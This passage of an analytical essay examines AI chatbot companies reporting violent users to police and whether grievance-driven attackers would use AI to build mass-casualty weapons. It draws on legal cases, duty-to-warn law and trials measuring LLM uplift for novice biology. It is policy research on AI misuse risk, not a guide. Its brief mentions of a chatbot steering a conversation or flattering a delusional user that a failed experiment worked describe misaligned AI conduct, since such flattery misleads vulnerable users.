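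Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that everything the company had reported was confirmed when they arrived, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report. The rope supports the fear of suicide, but the official's claim goes too far because investigators were still waiting for laboratory results and didn't know whether the man had really approached a killer for hire. The man denies that he meant to harm his son.

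He spent 54 days in custody. A court released him on August 13 because the police still had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

His lawyer argues that he committed no crime and was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. If that is a crime, the lawyer told the BBC, "everyone would have to go to prison". Brazilian law partly supports this argument, because an offence there generally begins only when a person starts to carry it out. The argument could well succeed as a defence against a murder charge, but it is weaker as an objection to the referral. A child's life may have been at stake, and the police had to investigate to find out whether the threat was real.

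The incomplete evidence is a bigger problem. The police say that OpenAI gave them the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court needs the whole exchange because the chatbot might have steered the conversation. A man who writes one violent sentence after a chatbot asks him ten questions inviting him to continue a story is different from one who brings up the same plan every night. OpenAI did not explain why it left out the replies. They could embarrass the company, but that would be a poor reason to withhold them.

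The referral may have saved a child, but it was a fairly easy test, because the police had an identifiable victim, a probable date and talk of means, and the case would probably have met OpenAI's 2025 threshold. It provides little evidence about the flexible criteria, which are meant for users who reveal much less.

### Two other cases that reached the police

A man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to Particle News. The FBI learned of the exchange and alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him on April 3, 2026. The account doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had reported him. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI system questions. He had a psychiatric history, however, and went from custody to involuntary hospital care.

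A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of places she often went. He received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring after OpenAI reported him, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. This may be the South Palm Beach case that OpenAI cites.

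None of the three men is known to have attacked the person he talked about, but the referrals may not be the reason, because most people who talk about killing never do it. The cases show that a referral can lead to supervision, a locked ward or weeks in a cell without charge, depending on what the local authorities do.

### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

The usual comparison is with therapists. In 1969, a student in California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence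 must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

Under California's current statute, the duty applies when a patient has told a psychotherapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by trying to warn both the victim and the police. Other states' rules differ, and some permit a warning without requiring one. Courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to threats against the public at large.

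Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users, may not know their real names, and has a vast number of conversations to judge. But it may have a written record of every word, and its staff have sometimes discussed whether to call the police.

California's statute on therapists' duty to warn would probably not have required a warning in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the June 2025 chats reportedly involved scenarios at a famous shopping mall, with no named victim. OpenAI's current criteria are broader in this respect than the therapist rule that people often want to apply to it.

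Patrícia Peck, a professor of digital law in Brazil, told the BBC that an ethical and sometimes legal duty to act arises once a chat points to a specific victim, available means and immediate risk. This standard is closer to the therapist's rule. It would cover the farmer and the Florida analyst but miss most mass attackers, who seldom give such details even to friends.

A call to the police can also fail, as it did in the Tarasoff case, where the police knew about the student and released him. Warning the victim might have been more useful, but a company can warn a potential victim only if it can identify and contact them and has enough evidence to justify frightening them.

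### Lawsuits and the Florida investigation

The Tumbler Ridge families and British Columbia's government argue that OpenAI should have called the police, but no court has yet decided whether the law required it to. The plaintiffs must show that the company owed the victims a duty and that a call would have made a difference. Whether it owed them a duty is uncertain because the law in most places doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

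They can argue that OpenAI took on a duty by choosing to monitor chats and review this one. That seems fair here, because a dozen employees had read the warning. But if courts hold a company responsible only for the warnings it reads, it will have a reason to read fewer. A better rule would base liability on whether the company made a reasonable effort to find and assess serious threats.

In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave publicly available information and did not encourage anything illegal. The investigation concerns what ChatGPT told the accused, while the Canadian lawsuits also concern what the company failed to tell the police, so a company could win one kind of case and lose the other.

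An earlier lawsuit over a suicide offers a partial precedent. A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son shot himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on what a chatbot company owes its users or the people those users might attack.

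### Laws and proposals on reporting

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual exploitation when they find it, although they don't have to search for it. Software can identify much of this material by matching images against known ones. Identifying a threat in a chat requires judgement, so applying the same rule to violence would produce many more mistakes.

US federal law mainly permits, rather than requires, services to disclose signs of violence. A service may hand over a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) uses almost the same words. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts but doesn't require them to report threats against other people.

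The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This requirement clearly covers social networks, but it is less clear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

Canadian ministers had obtained promises from OpenAI by late February. O'Leary's letter also commits the company to a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. These measures are sensible, but a letter is much harder to enforce than a statute. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but the company must then inform the person concerned in writing without delay. This notice protects the user's rights, but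 in a real emergency it could warn an attacker that the police are coming.

In the most recent demand, on December 3, 2026, 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they want chatbots to block information that makes gun violence easier. If a user shows interest in guns along with violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role-play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about guns, and serious threats to go to the police or a mental health crisis team. Finally, they want the companies to publish their gun policies in one place and keep auditing them.

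The group complains that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. The letter asks for meetings and has no legal force, and the companies had not responded when the report appeared. But its signers include prosecutors from New York City, Denver and Seattle, who decide what to do with many of the cases that a company might refer.

The crisis protocol addresses a real weakness, since models sometimes justify their replies as fiction. It would work only if it stayed in force in the next chat. A thriller writer could get stuck in it, so there should be a way out that doesn't depend on what he tells the chatbot, such as human review.

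### The privacy and civil-liberties case

Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. Part of the anger came from surprise that anyone might read their chats, but the objections go well beyond that.

One risk is that companies will report too many people. After a massacre, the public can see which chat a company should have reported, but the harm from an unnecessary referral stays mostly hidden. Lawsuits over missed attacks add to the pressure to report. Fernandes warns that the police could investigate anyone because of how an AI system interpreted their words. She wants safeguards that distinguish real threats from outbursts, fantasies and deliberate provocations.

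OpenAI makes about two referrals a day, which is still few for a service with roughly a billion users. That limits the total harm so far, but the harm to one person can be serious, such as losing his job after 54 days in custody. The number of referrals could also rise quickly if other companies adopt similar rules or lawmakers make reporting compulsory.

Police referral is particularly risky for people with mental illness. They are more likely to say strange or frightening things to a chatbot, and an officer who has read only the worst lines may arrive expecting an attacker. Roughly a fifth of the people US police have shot dead in the past decade showed signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post. The Strasbourg man may have needed hospital care, but he got it through an armed raid. A family doctor or a crisis team might have got him there with much less danger to everyone.

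Failing to intervene also harms people with mental illness, whose own lives may be ruined if they act on a delusion and kill someone. The choice of responder is therefore very important. A company could ask for a crisis team when a user seems confused and has no known weapon, and for the police when a user describes a gun, a target and a day. But the company may know only the user's city or email address, and many places have no crisis team to send.

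I think the most serious objection is that people will stop asking for help. The farmer told ChatGPT that he liked the feeling of seeing others suffer, and that he wanted to know where his wish to kill people came from. A therapist would want a patient to ask that question. Users frightened by their own thoughts may already hold back because of monitoring, and the prospect of a police visit gives them a stronger reason to. Users who have already decided to kill have little reason to ask.

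OpenAI accepts this argument in suicide cases. It said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy. Threats of violence are different because another person's life is at risk. But many attackers are also suicidal, and someone who wants to talk only about his own death can't be sure how a reviewer will read an angry remark about his father.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists, and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%. Such laws may lead patients to hide violent thoughts, or therapists to avoid patients who have them. The estimate seems too large to me, because few killers have told a therapist of their plans beforehand, and homicide rates change for many other reasons. Still, it suggests that a reporting rule could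 cause deaths as well as prevent them. AI companies could look for a similar effect by checking whether users mention violent thoughts less often after news of a referral.

Referrals across borders raise a further problem because governments define threats differently. In the Brazilian case, an American company passed a foreigner's private messages to an American agency, which passed them to his own government. That is defensible when a child may be in danger, but some governments would treat a furious message about the president as a plan to attack him. A company needs its own standard for what counts as violence, and it should refuse to report people to police forces that are likely to abuse the information.

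The person reported also has little chance to respond. The company might have misread a story, or someone else might have used his account, but he may not know which words led to the referral. Telling him in advance would defeat the purpose of the referral. Once the danger has passed, however, he and his lawyer should get the complete conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and the reason the company gave for reporting him.

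## Whether grievance-driven attackers would seek mass-casualty weapons

The eight attacks linked to chatbots killed 13 people besides the attackers. Expressive attackers add to catastrophic risk (the risk of thousands of deaths or more) only if some of them would use a far deadlier weapon once they could get one. Most such attackers have used guns, knives or vehicles. More capable AI will change little if they prefer these weapons, but it could change a great deal if they used them only because they couldn't manage anything deadlier.

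### Preference or lack of ability

Many attackers imitate earlier attacks, which suggests that they prefer a familiar form of violence. A student who injured two others at a Colorado high school in 2025 had tried to recreate an earlier attacker's photo and wore a shirt like one from Columbine, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *True Crime Community*. An epidemic would not let an attacker recreate such a scene, because it would kill strangers weeks later, while he was somewhere else, and nobody might ever connect it with him. He also couldn't choose the victims, so a weapon that might kill his own family first would be of little use to someone who hates one manager.

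Many of the active shooters the FBI studied had prepared for a week or less, which also seems to suggest that such attackers are unlikely to seek mass-casualty weapons. But someone who already owns a gun has little to prepare, so the short planning may only reflect how easy guns are to use. He might still choose a deadlier weapon if it were just as easy.

Columbine is evidence that some grievance-driven attackers kill fewer people than they want to because they lack the ability to kill more. The attackers placed bombs in the school that could have killed hundreds of people, but the bombs failed, and the shooting killed far fewer than they had hoped. Later attackers who copied the shooting were copying an attack that had been planned partly as a bombing.

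Some terrorists have also switched to simpler weapons after abandoning a harder plan. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots maintained by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers considered CBRN weapons first but left no record of it.

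Binder points out that a government might prefer not to push someone away from a CBRN plan that will probably fail and towards a conventional one that could work. A chatbot's refusal could also push someone towards a conventional attack. This risk is a good reason for a person to review the case after a chatbot refuses a serious request, but it doesn't justify helping, because nobody can be sure which plans will fail.

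### What lone actors have done with CBRN weapons

Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, compared lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. The lone actors and cells were behind fewer CBRN plots, and their plots were cruder and smaller. They were driven less by collective religious or nationalist causes than by narrow or "solipsistic" motives, which sound closer to a personal grievance.

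START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an account of a talk by Pinson, describes data on 458 plots and attacks from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors made up 14% of the perpetrators. About 51% of the events involving lone actors and small cells became attacks, compared with 42% for organisations. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that lone actors are more capable, because a plan that one person quietly drops never enters the data.

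Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors largely matched their CBRN ambitions to their abilities. This is reassuring only while their abilities stay low, because a person who chooses a modest plan because it is realistic might choose a bigger one if AI made it realistic too.

Binder's newer count runs to 2024 and includes 593 plots and attacks. Individuals account for 14.2% of them, or about 84. Of the 284 attacks that were carried out or attempted, only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all the biological attacks and attempts have used toxins, which are poisons that can't spread from person to person. CBRN agents are known to have killed 546 people in 35 years, fewer than two per attack, although the true number is probably higher.

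Most of these 593 events had an ideological motive, so they leave out many people with a private grievance. START's separate database of individuals includes such people. Of the 184 people in it who acted alone, 136 had what Binder calls criminal motives, meaning motives that were not ideological. This category might include extortion, but it also includes poisoning the public to punish an employer, which is expressive violence.

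The deadliest individuals in that database, twelve people who each killed at least five victims, were all in the criminal category. They killed 203 people in total, and only one of them is known to have had an advanced education. So a private motive does not rule out an interest in poison, and a threat model built around terrorists would miss these people. But they killed an average of 17 people each, which is comparable to the death toll of a very deadly shooting and far below that of a pandemic.

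### Two attackers with unusual access

Binder reports that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. The best-known case with a suspected insider is the anthrax letters posted to American news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from.

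If the FBI was right, a man with decades of training and access to a dangerous pathogen sent the anthrax letters that killed five people. Some of the letters told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators thought he may have wanted to revive support for his work on an anthrax vaccine, which would make him partly strategic. His case shows that someone with rare abilities may still not want mass casualties.

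The Germanwings crash is evidence to the contrary. In March 2015, a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. He had a history of severe depression and had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work. He had no known grievance against the passengers. He killed more than twice as many people as any lone gunman in American history, and he needed no new skills because his job already gave him the means.

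Even one pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner shows that a suicidal person with private reasons may kill many people at once. This appears to be rare, since hundreds of thousands of pilots fly airliners and perhaps ten are known or suspected to have crashed one on purpose in the past 50 years. But airlines screen their pilots, and long training probably removes many unstable people, so the share could be higher among unscreened people with access to a dangerous AI system.

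### People who would destroy humanity

A few writers have asked who would kill everyone if they could. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, while in the other there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can reach it. Which world is safer depends on who lives there. If everyone in the first is peaceful and the second is full of people who want to use the weapon, the first is the better place to live.

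Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, calls the danger from such people "agential risk". A framework that Torres first proposed in 2018 sorted them by identity and motive. Apocalyptic believers and radical environmentalists are two of the types, and another is people with idiosyncratic motives, such as a school shooter who hates the whole human race. The later work sorts them by goal instead:

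- killing a large part of humanity
- destroying civilisation
- starting a global or apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Few of the attackers described so far would meet this test. Nihilistic violent extremists who want society to collapse come closest. One of the Columbine attackers wrote about wiping out humanity, but he planned to attack one school. Fantasies about killing everyone are easy to write down, so they are weak evidence of what someone would do.

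Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) needs only a much weaker claim about motives. He argues that people are so varied that for any self-defeating act there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at a high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". If a technology ever made it easy to kill millions, even a tiny fraction of eight billion people would be enough to do it.

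This is hard to dispute for a weapon that anyone could make in an afternoon. For a weapon that takes skill and months of work, the danger comes from people who are both willing and able to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million is willing and one in 100,000 is able. If the two traits are independent, the world would have an average of 0.08 people with both. If AI made one person in 1,000 able, it would have eight. But the traits are probably related. Severe hatred or despair can ruin the concentration that hard technical work needs, while a career in a laboratory can produce both skill and a grievance.

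Another objection is that lone killers may be the wrong people to worry about. Torres discusses Luke Kemp's rival idea, "Agents of Doom", which focuses on those who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe, such as the powerful organisations that build dangerous technologies. Torres thinks the two approaches complement each other. That seems right for AI, because a lone attacker can use only what a company or laboratory has made available.

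Fear of the residual group can also make constant surveillance of everyone seem justified, since anyone might be a member. Such surveillance could make more people hate the society that watches them, and so enlarge the group it is meant to control.

### An expected-harm comparison

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much expected deaths depend on these rare people. Expected deaths per year equal the number of possible attackers, times the chance that each makes an attempt that year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths from each successful attempt.

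| | Number | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic groups | 10 | 1% | 5% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Aggrieved people | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 5 | 500 |

The totals are equal, but the strategic groups would succeed about once every 200 years and the aggrieved people about 100 times a year. A government would overlook the groups if it only counted attacks, or the aggrieved people if it only considered the worst case.

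Now suppose AI lets one in 10,000 attempts by aggrieved people kill 100,000 people. At 200 attempts a year, this adds 200 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. Aggrieved people would then cause 2,500 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the strategic groups.

The added deaths depend on how many of the 200 attempts become catastrophes:

| Share of attempts that kill 100,000 | How often that happens | Added expected deaths a year |
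|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Every 5 years | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 50 years | 2,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | Every 200 years | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | Every 5,000 years | 20 |

The share of attempts that become catastrophes matters more than the other inputs because it can vary more. It could plausibly be a thousand times higher or lower than a first guess. Even if every ordinary attack succeeded, that would add only 500 deaths.

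Past experience only loosely limits estimates of how likely an attempt is to kill 100,000 people. Suppose aggrieved people had made 200 attempts a year for 35 years, or 7,000 in all, and none had killed that many. By a standard statistical rule, something that has never happened in *n* tries could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is about one in 2,300 attempts, or about 8,600 expected deaths a year. Most of those 35 years also came before AI could help attackers.

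The comparison also assumes that only the aggrieved people use AI. If AI raised the strategic groups' chance of success from 5% to 25%, that would also add 2,000 deaths and make the two totals equal again. Anyone who uses this kind of calculation to argue that expressive attackers are the greater danger therefore has to explain why AI would help them more than it would help strategic groups.

One way to estimate the share better is to split it into parts. If 1% of aggrieved attackers wanted a mass-casualty weapon, 10% of those kept working on it for long enough, and 10% of those succeeded with AI's help, the share would be one in 10,000. Researchers have begun to measure the last of these rates but know very little about the first two.

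Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar but much more careful estimate. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic without direction from an organisation. If AI became good at laboratory coaching and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths a year.

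Righetti's model represents motive as the share of people who would try to make a virus in a given year. The baseline guess ranges from 0.01 to 0.3 per million, depending on people's training. In the AI scenario, the guess doubles for people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. Nobody has counted the people who would try, and if the true share were ten times higher, expected deaths would be about ten times higher too.

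Other forecasts cover more than lone attackers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that opinions varied widely on the risk of an outbreak of this size in 2028, a spread that a median can hide.

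### How much AI helps novices in biology

The largest laboratory trial so far found little benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet only, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

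The difference is only four people against five, which is too small to show that AI is useless. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI did get further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and forecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

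The models were also worse than today's. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models often gave wrong advice. On one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI reached the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

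AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On one long written test, AI made no clear difference.

A much larger trial covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports how 67 experts graded the work of 527 teams playing attackers. Uplift was below the researchers' threshold for concern overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology was the area of least concern. The paper also lists earlier trials, including two in 2024 that found no significant uplift and one that measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude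 Opus 4.

Developers sometimes have to decide with far less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much the company's new model and Kimi K3, an older Chinese model, helped novices with planning. The comparison is sensible because attackers can already use Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, but a trial that small could easily miss a real difference. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

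Specialists disagree about what inexperience still prevents. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) collected the views of experts, who said that the unwritten skills of laboratory work make uplift hard to measure. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate the barrier these skills pose. They say a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks and follow a known procedure within months, but needs years to develop the judgement to solve new problems. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that even the easier work is hard to complete in eight weeks, though bad advice from the models caused some of the failures.

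### Isolated, unstable or impatient people

Hong and colleagues' participants were partly isolated, because the organisers gave them no technical guidance and blocked email and messaging. But they had an equipped laboratory, materials, pay and no reason to hide. A lone attacker would have to arrange the laboratory, materials and money himself, and his purchases might make someone suspicious. AI can replace some of a colleague's advice, but it can't give him the colleague's job or access.

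Mental instability probably makes AI's help harder to use. Someone doing long technical work has to notice his own mistakes and accept when his results are bad. A person with delusions may do neither, and a chatbot that tends to agree with him could tell him that a failed experiment had worked. This might only waste his time, but nobody has tested it, and he could still hurt himself or others by accident.

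The evidence is strongest for impatience as an obstacle. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many of the 39 sessions, even though they were paid to attend. But hatred can keep an isolated, aggrieved person going for much longer. A former mathematics professor living alone in Montana sent bombs to strangers for 17 years and killed three people.

The people best placed to use AI for a mass-casualty weapon are therefore probably unlike the typical school shooter. A resentful but disciplined laboratory worker is a more worrying user than an angry teenager who wants to act within days. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that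 could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

More capable AI could weaken this protection, because a system that does the work itself requires less effort from its user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that can already plan and carry out physical experiments on their own. Researchers who run uplift trials could track the change by reporting when and why participants give up, as well as how many succeed. If fewer participants gave up with each new model, impatience would be protecting the public less, even if the success rate had not yet changed.
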